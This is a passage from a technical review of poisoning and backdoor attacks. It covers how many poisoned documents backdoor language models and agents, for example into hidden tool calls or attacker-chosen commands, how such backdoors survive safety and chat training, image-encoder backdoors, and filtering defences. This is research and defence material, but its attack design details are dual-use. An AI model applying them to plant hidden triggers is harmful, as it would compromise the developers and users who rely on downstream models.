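The formula gives an 80% success rate at about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000, so the poisoned share falls from 3% to 0.034%. The formula only summarizes the trend, and the researchers warn that slightly different data points could have produced a different equation. It also can't give a success rate above 86%, although one model trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of the triggered requests.

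That model refused every harmful request without the trigger and 93% of those with a phrase similar to it. It lost some general ability, scoring 75% on an easy science test where the original model scored 95%. But a model fine-tuned without any poison scored only 50%, so the loss came from the fine-tuning data as a whole, and a developer couldn't have used it to detect the attack.

The researchers repeated the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data, but GPT-3.5-turbo needed more of them than Llama did. The researchers couldn't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method. When they trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German instead, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether they fine-tuned on 1,000,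 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

The learning rate affected the number of poisons needed more than the amount of clean data did. In a set of 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 90 poisons to pass an 80% attack success rate at the lowest learning rate tested, but only 20 at a rate sixteen times as high. Llama also needed fewer poisons at higher rates. An attacker who contributes to someone else's dataset doesn't choose the learning rate, so they can't know exactly how many poisons to supply.

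The order of the examples also matters. Poisons worked best when Souly and colleagues scattered them at random, as in an ordinary shuffled dataset. When all the poisons came first, the clean examples that followed mostly erased the backdoor. When they came last, 100 or more worked about as well as scattered ones, but 20 failed, even though 20 at the beginning could leave a working backdoor. The researchers have no good explanation for this. Poisons at the end were also much less effective when the learning rate fell steadily during training, because the last steps then barely changed the weights.

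### How much clean training undoes

Souly and colleagues continued training several backdoored models on clean data. In Pythia, the success rate of the German backdoor declined slowly over at least 1,700 further steps. Backdoors that all worked almost perfectly at first faded at different speeds, depending on how the researchers had distributed the poisoned examples among the batches. They compared only three distributions and drew no general rule. In a separate test with five fully poisoned batches, clean training also made the model less likely to react to phrases that resembled the trigger. Poisoning early in training could therefore leave a backdoor that is weaker and also harder to find by accident.

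Fine-tuning removed the backdoor more thoroughly. After Llama was fine-tuned on 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on at the beginning.

Training against the behaviour took far fewer examples. The researchers trained the models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. About 100 such examples brought the attack's success rate below 30% on GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 brought it to nearly zero on Pythia. This test favours the defender, because the examples targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have to cover that behaviour by chance. The researchers also didn't test the gibberish backdoor against realistic post-training (the stages that turn a pretrained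 model into an assistant), so their 250 documents are enough to backdoor a pretrained model but may not be enough to backdoor a finished product.

### Harder behaviours take more poison

Switching to gibberish or German is a simple change that does little harm. Several Anthropic researchers worked on the study, and the company says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier work found harder to plant. Two studies from 2026 suggest that such behaviours can require many more poisoned examples.

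*SilentCall* (2026) examines backdoors that make an AI agent issue a hidden tool call, which is a request to run an outside program. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the attack success rate was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data, and installation became common only from about 1,000. Installation showed no steady trend with the share of poisoned examples in the data.

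This is independent evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama experiment. But the threshold is more than twenty times the roughly 30 poisoned examples that the Llama formula gives. The two studies differ in behaviour, model, training settings and required success rate, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from the behaviour alone.

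*SilentCall* also found that clean data helps keep a backdoor hidden, an effect the success rate doesn't measure. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models produced the hidden call on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. With fewer clean examples, the call was more likely to appear without the trigger, which would reveal the attack. An attack that needs 1,000 poisoned examples is therefore more likely to be noticed if the fine-tuning set has only a few hundred clean ones.

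In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They poisoned only the pretraining data and then trained each model on clean data to operate a computer through typed commands, so the backdoor had to survive this training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. About 500,000 short poisoned documents made up 0.1% of this data.

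| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text that can occur in the user's own request | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string that the attacker has to insert | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

These rates count a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts. Single-attempt rates are lower. For the 92.7% result, the single-attempt rate could be anywhere from about 8%, if all the prompts were equally vulnerable, to just under 93%, if nearly every vulnerable prompt worked every time. Hu and colleagues argue that the looser standard is appropriate because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

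Attack success rose with model size even though the number and share of poisoned examples stayed the same. This is consistent with the suggestion that larger models learn more from each poisoned example. Souly and colleagues cite earlier evidence from fine-tuning that is also consistent with it.

Hu and colleagues then reduced the number of poisoned documents for the 4-billion-parameter model, using the rare string as the trigger. The success rate was 20% with the full 500,000 documents, 0.8% with 50,000 and 1.4% with 2,500. They trained only one model per setting and attribute the slight rise from 0.8% to 1.4% to chance. The command never appeared without the trigger, so even 1.4% is a real effect, but few attackers would consider that rate reliable.

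The 2,500 documents are ten times as many as the 250 in the gibberish experiment, but they are much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so the total amount of poisoned text is nearly the same (500,000 tokens compared with 420,000). That amount made every model produce gibberish, but it rarely got the agent to run the command. The results show that the number of poisoned documents needed for one behaviour can't be assumed for another. They don't contradict the claim that this number matters more than the poisoned share of the training data, because Hu and colleagues never varied the amount of clean data.

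How the attacker writes the poison can matter as much as the number of poisoned documents. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, poisons that stated the rule in prose led to the 92.7% success rate, while the same amount of poison written as sample conversations led to 3.2%. The researchers think that later training on clean conversations easily overwrites a conversational pattern but leaves a stated fact intact.

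The number of poisoned examples needed should also depend on how complex the trigger is. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) treats the trigger as a rule that determines which inputs activate the backdoor. A fixed phrase is a very simple rule. An attacker could instead choose a rule that nobody can recognise without a secret key, but poisoning can only install a rule that the model is able to learn from examples. The paper therefore compares how many examples it takes to install a backdoor with how many a defender needs to reconstruct its trigger, for rules of varying complexity.

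### Getting 250 documents into the corpus

In all these experiments, researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. A real attacker has to get them there, and Anthropic argues that this step, rather than the number of documents, was already the main obstacle. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

How hard it is to plant poisoned documents depends on the source. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated for public comment sections, an attacker who needs 250 documents would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages. Few comments are 1,680 tokens long, so the attacker might need a larger number of shorter ones. Wikipedia may be easier to poison. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of its tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public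 pretraining dataset. That is well above the share that 250 poisons make up in any row of the table.

Needing only a small, fixed number of poisoned documents still helps attackers in the long run. If developers collect more text for each new model, attackers have more places to plant documents but need about the same number. This assumes that the pattern continues well beyond 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, which none of these experiments tested. It also assumes that developers don't get better at filtering out the poison.

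### Ten examples in the attacker's own fine-tuning

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, demonstrated a backdoor with far fewer poisoned examples. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, which relays a report in The Register, says she first fine-tuned an open model to use a different JavaScript coding style even when the user told it not to. Ten poisoned examples were then enough to make the model reliably write code with a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on the user's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. The French article *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* describes the hidden behaviours as active only under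 specific conditions, as in other backdoors.

Ten is well below the counts in the other fine-tuning experiments, but Paxton-Fear ran the fine-tuning herself. Someone who does that can choose the learning rate, decide how much clean data to include, start again if the backdoor doesn't work, and train the model on the same ten examples many times. In the Llama experiment, the model trained on each poisoned example only once. An attacker who slips ten examples into another developer's dataset has none of this control and usually can't test the result. Digital Trends also gives no success rate or number of test prompts, so "reliably" can't be compared with the 80% or 90% thresholds used elsewhere.

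Her experiment is more relevant to model poisoning, in which the attacker publishes the finished model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post by Microsoft's security researchers, describes both poisoned model checkpoints and poisoned datasets as threats to coding agents. An attacker who publishes a checkpoint can use as many poisoned examples as the backdoor requires, but a developer who downloads it may train it further.

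## Does a backdoor planted before release survive fine-tuning?

Whether further training removes a backdoor depends partly on how the attacker planted it. Some attackers only add examples to the pretraining data, while others have the weights and train or edit them before publishing the model.

An attacker who only supplies data can affect models from honest, well-known developers, and the same planted pages may end up in every model trained on the same web crawl. But this attacker doesn't know the architecture or the later training stages, can't choose when the poisons appear in training, and usually can't test the result. An attacker who controls the weights can use any number of poisons with any labels, prepare the backdoor for the victim's fine-tuning, test it and try again. This attacker can even publish instructions with the model on which layers to leave frozen, but somebody has to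 download the model from them.

### Why clean training may leave a backdoor in place

Let L_b be a loss that is low when the model gives the attacker's output after the trigger, and let L_c be the victim's loss on clean data. One fine-tuning step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇L_c, which changes the backdoor loss by about

ΔL_b ≈ −η ∇L_b · ∇L_c.

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* uses the inner product of two gradients, those of the backdoor loss and the fine-tuning loss, to explain when fine-tuning overwrites a backdoor. The formula has the same form as the one behind gradient matching. If the inner product is negative, a fine-tuning step raises the backdoor loss and the backdoor fades. If it is close to zero, the step barely changes the backdoor loss.

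As in pretraining, clean fine-tuning data seldom contains the trigger, so it doesn't directly counteract the backdoor. For example, a language model represents each input token with a vector of numbers called an embedding. If a trigger word never appears in the fine-tuning data, its embedding gets no gradient and stays as the attacker set it.

But the later layers do process clean text, so fine-tuning can change them in ways that weaken the backdoor by accident. Suppose a sentiment classifier scores a word with embedding e as w·e, and a positive score means praise. At first w is (1, 0), so the word "great", with embedding (2, 1), scores 2, and the trigger, with embedding (3, −1), scores 3. Fine-tuning then changes w to (0.3, 1). "Great" still scores 1.6, because clean reviews contain the word and training keeps its score positive, but the trigger now scores −0.1. If the attacker had given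 the trigger the same embedding as "great", it would also have scored 1.6. A backdoor should therefore last longer if it relies on something that training on the victim's data preserves.

### Poisoned image captions

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested the data-only attacker on models like CLIP, which learn from captioned images collected on the web. These models have an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that an image's features are similar to those of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions. Developers then use the model in one of two ways, neither of which changes the image encoder's weights. In zero-shot classification, they compare an image's features with those of descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and choose the closest, with no further training. In frozen-extractor transfer, they train a new final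 layer on the image features.

Nobody reviews the captions in these datasets, so the attacker's captions don't have to match the images. Carlini and Terzis added the target image itself with captions describing the class they wanted. They varied the captions because training can also fit a mismatched pair by changing the text encoder, which wouldn't help this attacker. With many captions and one image, changing the image's features is the easier way to fit them all.

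Carlini and Terzis poisoned three of 3 million training pairs (0.0001%), and zero-shot classification then gave the target image the attacker's chosen label, one of 1,000, in 40% of cases. When they poisoned 15 of 15 million pairs, the rate was 20%. They trained 32 models to measure each rate, so the standard error of the 40% rate is about 9 percentage points if each model counts as one trial.

The backdoor attack pasted a small patch, covering less than 1% of each image, onto various images and added captions of the chosen class. With 300 poisons (0.01% of the data), the attack success rate in zero-shot classification was about 50%. The patch had come to dominate the image features. Two unrelated images normally had a similarity of about 0.1 out of a maximum of 1, but the average rose to 0.78 when both had the patch.

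Carlini and Terzis froze the poisoned model's feature extractor and trained a new final layer on 50,000 clean ImageNet images. The targeted attack worked on the new classifier whenever it worked in zero-shot classification, but the backdoor sometimes worked zero-shot and failed with the new layer. They don't explain why. One possible reason is that zero-shot classification compares the patched image with text much like the poisoned captions, whereas the new layer learns its class boundaries from clean images and may put patched images in another class.

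They also found that with 300 poisons, the similarity between patched images stayed about the same whether the dataset held 50,000 clean pairs or 3 million. With 75 poisons, it weakened once the dataset exceeded a million pairs. The result with 300 poisons resembles Souly and colleagues' later finding that the number of poisons needed to backdoor a language model stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. Larger image encoders were also easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on an encoder with a million parameters, worked on some copies of one with 5 million, and worked consistently at about 30 million.

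### Poisoned text after chat training

A language model usually goes through much more training before release, and this training updates weights throughout the network. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which (100 million) came from the attacker. They then turned the models into chatbots with clean data, first through instruction tuning and then through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Both stages included examples meant to make the model refuse harmful requests.

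The poisons were sample conversations in the formats of five other chatbots, because the attacker wouldn't know which format the victim would use. Zhang and colleagues tested each behaviour on separate models.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger needed | After instruction tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeat the prompt, which may contain private instructions | Yes | In models above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than a handcrafted request did from clean models |
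| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Favour a chosen product or a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after both stages. By that standard, three of the four attacks persisted, but only the gibberish attack worked nearly every time.

When they reduced the poison for the gibberish attack to 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens, the attack still clearly persisted in models of every size. That is a little more than twice the text in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues, who tested their gibberish attack only on the pretrained model. A similarly small amount of poison can therefore survive ordinary chat training, at least when the behaviour is this simple and the attacker writes the poisons as conversations.

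The attack on harmful requests may have failed because clean safety training removed the backdoor, or because the models never learned it properly. The safety data paired harmful requests with refusals, so it trained against most of what the backdoor had to do, even though it didn't include the trigger. No clean example discouraged gibberish so directly. However, after the trigger the models often produced incoherent text instead of a refusal or a useful answer, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that models with so little pretraining couldn't follow the pattern. They report only individual examples from before chat training, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

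Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, in which safety training failed to remove backdoors. Hubinger's team had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning finished models on large amounts of malicious data, which requires access to the weights. The two results therefore concern different attackers and don't necessarily conflict.

The more recent agent experiment by Hu and colleagues added a third clean stage, reinforcement learning on computer tasks with checkable answers. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-text trigger, the attack success rate over 32 attempts was 92.0% after instruction tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare-string trigger, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. DPO and reinforcement learning removed little of either backdoor.

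The backdoor's success rate was low in the pretrained model, which hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests, and rose once instruction tuning on clean data taught it that format. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would have underestimated the danger. General benchmarks wouldn't have revealed the backdoor either, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on them after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The backdoor also activated just as often on variants of the ordinary trigger that weren't in the poisoned data.

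Hu and colleagues' poisons in the form of sample conversations mostly faded, and those with the rare-string trigger had a final success rate of 0.0%. Zhang and colleagues used only conversations as poisons, but most of their attacks persisted. The difference may come from how closely the clean data resembled the attack. An agent's clean training consists of requests followed by commands, so it teaches the model other responses in the same situation as the poisoned conversations. However, the two studies used different models and data, and neither tested this explanation directly.

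Both studies also leave out a stage that many developers now add between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on a larger share of high-quality text. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how well poison would survive this stage.

### Tying the trigger to a frozen layer

An attacker who has a network's weights can choose where in the network to put the backdoor. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses this to create a latent backdoor, which has no effect until the victim adds a particular class to the model. For example, the attacker might publish a network that recognises celebrities. After a company adapts it to recognise employees, the network identifies anyone wearing the trigger as one chosen employee.

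The attack resembles feature collision, but changes the weights instead of a training picture. Let f_k(x) be the output of layer k for image x, and let φ be the typical output of that layer for pictures of the employee. The attacker trains the network to minimise

L_clean + λ‖f_k(x with trigger) − φ‖²,

where L_clean is the ordinary classification loss and λ sets the weight of the backdoor. Any face with the trigger then has nearly the same features at layer k as the employee. Before releasing the network, the attacker puts back the original final layer, so that the employee isn't among its classes and tests of those classes have nothing to find. When the company adds the employee and trains on clean photographs, it teaches the later layers to recognise those features. The victim's own data completes the backdoor.

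The attacker has to guess a class that the later task will include. They need pictures of that class and some pictures of other classes from a similar task, but not the victim's training data. The original task can be quite different from the later one. In one test, Yao and colleagues turned a face recogniser into an iris recogniser. They also optimised the trigger's pattern for the chosen class, which made a large difference. On traffic signs, random patterns succeeded less than 20% of the time.

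| Later task | Success with 3 to 50 pictures of the chosen class | Success with one picture | Accuracy on clean pictures (with a clean original model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% (96.0%) |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% (84.7%) |
| Faces | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% (97.4%) |
| Irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% (90.4%) |

On faces, the backdoored models were almost 6 percentage points less accurate than clean ones, although Yao and colleagues describe the accuracy of backdoored and clean models as comparable. A victim would need a clean version of the model to discover the difference.

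The number of retrained layers matters mainly because it determines whether layer k, where the backdoor is placed, stays frozen. In the 16-layer face and iris networks, the attack succeeded every time with the backdoor in layer 14, whether the victim retrained the last two layers or only the last one. If layer k and all earlier layers are frozen, the trigger produces the same features at layer k no matter how long the victim trains on clean data or at what learning rate. If the victim also retrains layer k or earlier layers, those features can change. An attacker could respond by placing the backdoor nearer the input, but success fell sharply when Yao and colleagues tried this. Early layers can have tens of thousands of outputs, and the optimisation often failed to match them all. Of the four defences they tested, only retraining several layers disrupted the attack.

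In 2019, an attacker could reasonably expect users to freeze most layers during fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues cite tutorials from Google and Facebook that recommended retraining only the last layer, and the attacker could put the same advice in the model's instructions.

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, apply a similar idea to image encoders pretrained without labels. The attacker needs one or more reference pictures of the chosen class, such as a stop sign, and a collection of unlabelled images, which need not be the encoder's original training data. Training the encoder then has three aims:

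- An image with the trigger gets nearly the same features as the reference picture.
- The reference picture keeps the features it had in the clean encoder, so that later classifiers still recognise it.
- Other clean images keep their features too, so that the encoder remains useful.

Jia and colleagues say that extending the latent backdoor to such encoders would take a large amount of labelled data for the later task, and that it worked less well even with this data. BadEncoder can also prepare one encoder for several later tasks at once. In one test, they pretrained the encoder on CIFAR-10, the victim used it to recognise traffic signs, and the attack success rate was 99%. In most of their tests, the backdoor lowered the later classifier's accuracy by no more than 1 percentage point. The attack also worked on encoders released by Google and OpenAI, including CLIP.

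These classifiers use the encoder as a fixed feature extractor, so the high success rates don't show that the backdoor would survive end-to-end fine-tuning. Attacking CLIP is even easier when it is used zero-shot, because the victim does no training that could weaken the backdoor.

Researchers have since looked for less conspicuous triggers. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) uses concepts already present in ordinary pictures instead of an added patch. The attacker controls the training of the final classifier, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive anyone else's fine-tuning. It might survive that less well than a patch-based backdoor, because clean pictures would sometimes contain the concept with a correct label, and training on them would weaken the backdoor.

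### When the victim retrains every layer

The weight-poisoning attack of 2020 was a test of end-to-end fine-tuning. Its target was BERT, a language model that developers commonly adapted to classify text, and the triggers were rare strings of letters. To prepare the backdoor for fine-tuning, the attacker minimises

L_b + λ max(0, −∇L_b · ∇L_c).

The second term is positive only when a training step on clean data would raise the backdoor loss, so minimizing it favors weights at which clean training and backdoor training don't conflict. The attacker computes the clean-data gradient, ∇L_c, on the victim's fine-tuning data or, if that isn't available, on data for a similar task.

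Before this training, the attacker also replaces the trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words typical of the desired class, such as "great" and "amazing" for positive reviews. The victim's data is likely to contain such words, and fine-tuning on it is likely to keep their meaning intact.

The success rate is the share of triggered texts from the other class that the fine-tuned model assigns to the attacker's target class. The victim fine-tuned the model for three passes over the data at either a moderate learning rate (0.00002, with batches of 32) or a higher one (0.00005, with batches of 8).

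| Task | Data available to the attacker | Success at the moderate rate | Success at the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | The victim's | 100% | 63% |
| Film reviews | Other reviews | 100% | 50–56% |
| Offensive posts | The victim's | 100% | 100% |
| Offensive posts | Other posts | 97–100% | 82–91% |
| Spam | The victim's | 58% | – |
| Spam | Other emails | 61% | – |

The attacker therefore didn't need the victim's data to poison a classifier of reviews or offensive posts. But for spam, using emails other than the victim's lowered the filter's score on clean messages from 99 to 69 out of 100, which would probably reveal the attack. The paper suggests that the spam filter was hard to attack because spam emails contain so many other signs that they are spam.

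Preparing for fine-tuning made the most difference when the attacker's data was a poor match for the victim's. When the attacker used reviews from the film site IMDb, plain training on poisoned examples had a 14.5% success rate after the victim fine-tuned at the moderate rate, compared with 100% for the full method.

The drop at the higher learning rate seems to come from the size of the steps rather than their number. When the victim of the review attack changed only the learning rate, success fell from 100% to 65%. Cutting only the batch size, from 32 to 8, quadrupled the number of steps on the same data, but success was still 99.7%. A likely reason is that the formula for ΔL_b holds only for small steps. Its error grows with η², and the attacker's extra term doesn't control that error. Using the higher learning rate while planting the backdoor didn't help. But victims have a reason to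 avoid such rates, because the higher rate and smaller batches together also lowered a clean model's accuracy on film reviews from 92.9% to 90.9%.

Training on more clean data can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted one in Llama by fine-tuning, and 100,000 clean examples nearly removed it. They had not designed the poisoned examples to survive later training, and nearly all of the trigger's effect had to come from weights that clean text also changes. The BERT results therefore better indicate what an attacker who can plan for the victim's fine-tuning could achieve, but BERT is small by current standards, and its victims trained it for one narrow classification task.

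### A backdoor that waits for prompt learning

In prompt learning, a developer adapts a model without changing its weights. For an image model, the developer trains a pattern of pixels, called a visual prompt, and adds it to every input. A fixed list then matches some of the model's original classes to the new task's classes, so the output for one ImageNet class might now mean "automobile". In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor meant to work only when an image carries both a trigger and a learned prompt.

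The attacker has to anticipate a prompt that the victim hasn't yet trained. Yang and colleagues do this by alternating between two steps. They train their own prompt on data resembling the victim's, then train the model to misclassify triggered images carrying that prompt while still classifying clean images correctly. The victim later trains a new prompt on clean data. With a ResNet50 model, the attack success rate was 98.7% on CIFAR-10, 99.2% on house numbers and 96.9% on satellite images. On a backdoored ResNet18, the rate was still 97.3% when the victim's prompt was a patch on the image instead of the border the attacker had used.

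Without a prompt, the trigger put only 0.10% of images in the attacker's class, the same rate as for a clean model and as chance among 1,000 classes. This result needs replicating because some figures from the same test are inconsistent with the rest of the paper. Yang and colleagues report that the clean and backdoored ResNet50 models both misclassified 24.16% of triggered ImageNet images. But the backdoored model misclassified about 28% of ordinary ImageNet images, and adding a trigger shouldn't have made it more accurate.

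The attacker needs to know roughly what the later task will be. In the main tests, Yang and colleagues gave half of each task's training data to the attacker and the other half to the victim. This also made the backdoored model more accurate on the task. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored ResNet50 reached 91% accuracy with a prompt, compared with 52% for a clean one, although its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76% to 72%. A victim who tested the model only on the new task would probably be satisfied with it.

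When the attacker backdoored a ResNet18 using photographs from another dataset that were similar to those in CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy was the same as with a clean model. With pictures of faces, the attack succeeded 79.3% of the time, but the adapted model classified only 11.5% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing.

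Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that the victim must also use prompt learning and follow the provider's list of classes, and that researchers know of no such attack on a deployed system. Prompt learning never updates the weights that hold the backdoor, so BadBone's high success rates don't apply to a victim who fine-tunes those weights.

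## Which defences stop these attacks, and at what cost?

Feature collision gives a picture labelled "dog" the features of a fish, and this mismatch makes the picture easy to find. A developer who has the pretrained network can compute the features of every training picture before fine-tuning and look for pictures whose labels differ from those of pictures with similar features.

### Comparing a picture with its neighbours

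Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) describe a filter in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. For each training picture, the filter finds the k pictures with the closest features. It removes the training picture if its label differs from the most common label among those k.

The choice of k matters because a poison's nearest neighbours can include other poisons with the same label. Suppose five poisoned images labelled "dog" surround a target fish in feature space. Each poison's four nearest neighbours may be the other poisons. With k = 5, "dog" then wins by four votes to one and the defence keeps the poison. With k = 10, at least six neighbours are clean images, mostly of fish, so the defence removes it. In general, k should be more than twice the number of poisons.

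The developer doesn't know that number, but can base k on the size of the largest class, N. In tests on eight networks, the filter stopped every Convex Polytope attack once k exceeded N, and Peri and colleagues recommend a value between N and 2N. A larger neighbourhood can contain two whole classes, and the filter then starts to remove good pictures. With 50 pictures per class, a clean picture of a fish has at most 49 other fish among its neighbours but may have 50 dogs, so the filter could remove it.

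Peri and colleagues compared the filter with four other defences. They counted only attacks that had worked without a defence, so the baseline success rate was 100%.

| Defence | Feature collision: attacks stopped | Feature collision: clean pictures removed | Convex Polytope: attacks stopped | Convex Polytope: clean pictures removed | Convex Polytope: accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
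| Nearest neighbours | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 4.3% | 93.9% |
| Removing pictures far from their class centre | 50% | 1.0% | 99% | 9.1% | 93.4% |
| One-class SVM (a standard outlier detector) | 37.5% | 1.0% | 29.9% | 7.1% | 91.7% |
| Removing pictures at random | 12.5% | 10.0% | 33.2% | 10.0% | 91.3% |
| Extractor trained on adversarial examples | – | – | 98.6% | – | 85.2% |

The feature-collision test used the small AlexNet with end-to-end fine-tuning and 50 watermarked poisons per target. The nearest-neighbour filter found 799 of 800 poisons, and accuracy was 74.6%, about what this network reaches on clean data. Because there were only 16 attacks, the filter's true failure rate could be as high as about 17%. The Convex Polytope test had more attacks, with 102 sets of five poisons, and the filter found all 510 poisons. Training the extractor on adversarial examples protected it almost as well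 but lowered accuracy by about 9 points.

The filter's success rate fell once the target's class had less than about 70% as many pictures as the others, because the poisons had too few clean neighbours. Copying the pictures in the small class until all classes were the same size restored nearly perfect protection.

### When the poisons win the vote

Aghakhani and colleagues tested the same filter against Bullseye Polytope, using frozen feature extractors and 500 fine-tuning images (50 per class). The table gives the attack success rates.

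| Neighbours (k) | Bullseye Polytope, 5 poisons | Convex Polytope, 5 poisons | Bullseye Polytope, 10 poisons | Convex Polytope, 10 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.5% | 37.25% | 57.75% | 51.25% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 6.75% | 49.25% | 14% |
| 8 | 1.25% | 0% | 31.25% | 3.25% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.25% | 26.5% | 2.25% |
| 22 | 0% | 0% | 0.25% | 0% |

Bullseye Polytope survives much better when k is small, but it fails at about the k that the rule predicts, 10 for five poisons and 22 for ten. The recommended k of at least 50 would have stopped both attacks. Stopping them meant removing about 21 clean pictures, or 4% of the set.

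When the poisons outnumber the clean pictures of the target's class, most of the poisons pass the filter. The filter is also less effective when the target belongs to none of the classes. When Aghakhani and colleagues used pictures of flowers as targets, 66% of the attacks still succeeded at k = 50. Stopping all of them required a k above 150, which removed more than 70 pictures, 45 of them clean.

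Removing the pictures farthest from their class centre fails sooner because poisons move the centre. Suppose a class's clean pictures sit at 0 on a line and its poisons at 1. If poisons are a tenth of the class, the centre is at 0.1 and the poisons are much farther from it than the clean pictures, but if they are half the class, the centre is at 0.5 and both groups are equally far away. When Aghakhani and colleagues tested this defence against Bullseye Polytope with 25 poisons, removing 40% of the data lowered the attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%.

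Huang and colleagues recommend that developers limit how much of each class comes from any one source, which makes such majorities less likely. This limit doesn't help if the attacker can post under many names.

The attacker in these tests didn't know about the filter. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that an attacker who did could place extra poisons close to the first ones, so that more survive the vote. They didn't test this, so the zeros in the table apply only to an unsuspecting attacker.

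### Poisons that don't collide

The filter may also miss attacks that don't rely on collisions. Huang and colleagues argue that MetaPoison could weaken the filter because its poisons lay outside the target's class in feature space, where a neighbour vote is less likely to reject them. They base this on a plot of a single attack and report no test of the filter.

In a related test that supports this concern, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, found that gradient matching succeeded in 90% of 20 trials despite the nearest-neighbour filter, about its usual rate without any defence. Gradient matching is designed to attack models trained from scratch, so the result shows a weakness of the filter but doesn't measure how well the filter works in fine-tuning.

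### Rejecting examples that lower accuracy

Other defences measure how each training example affects the model. Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) trains a classifier with and without each suspicious example and discards the example if including it lowers accuracy too much. This suits attacks meant to raise the error rate, but targeted poisons barely change accuracy, so RONI has almost nothing to detect. The StingRay attack also discards any poison that does noticeable harm before using the rest.

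Suciu and colleagues therefore built a target-aware version. It starts from an input that the model has misclassified, adds each training example in turn to small random subsets of the data, and counts how often the retrained classifiers get that input wrong. This can still miss poisons that work only as a group. For example, if the target's score is 5 points above the threshold for the correct label and each poison lowers it by 1, one poison won't change the label, but six will. The developer must also know which input was attacked, so the method is more useful for investigating an attack than for preventing one.

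Another tested defence uses micromodels, which are classifiers trained on separate time periods. The micromodels vote on every training example, on the assumption that a short attack can corrupt only a few of the micromodels.

Suciu and colleagues couldn't run any of these defences on their image network. RONI would have required training more than 50,000 networks for each threshold, and the micromodels needed reliable dates, which the images lacked. The results below come from conventional classifiers for security data, trained without a pretrained network. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier.

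| Task | Attack success | Fixed by RONI | Fixed by target-aware RONI | Fixed by micromodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 50% | 0% | 15% | No result: rejected all the data |
| Predicting which software flaws will be exploited | 6% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Predicting data breaches | 34% | No result: timed out | 20% | 55% |

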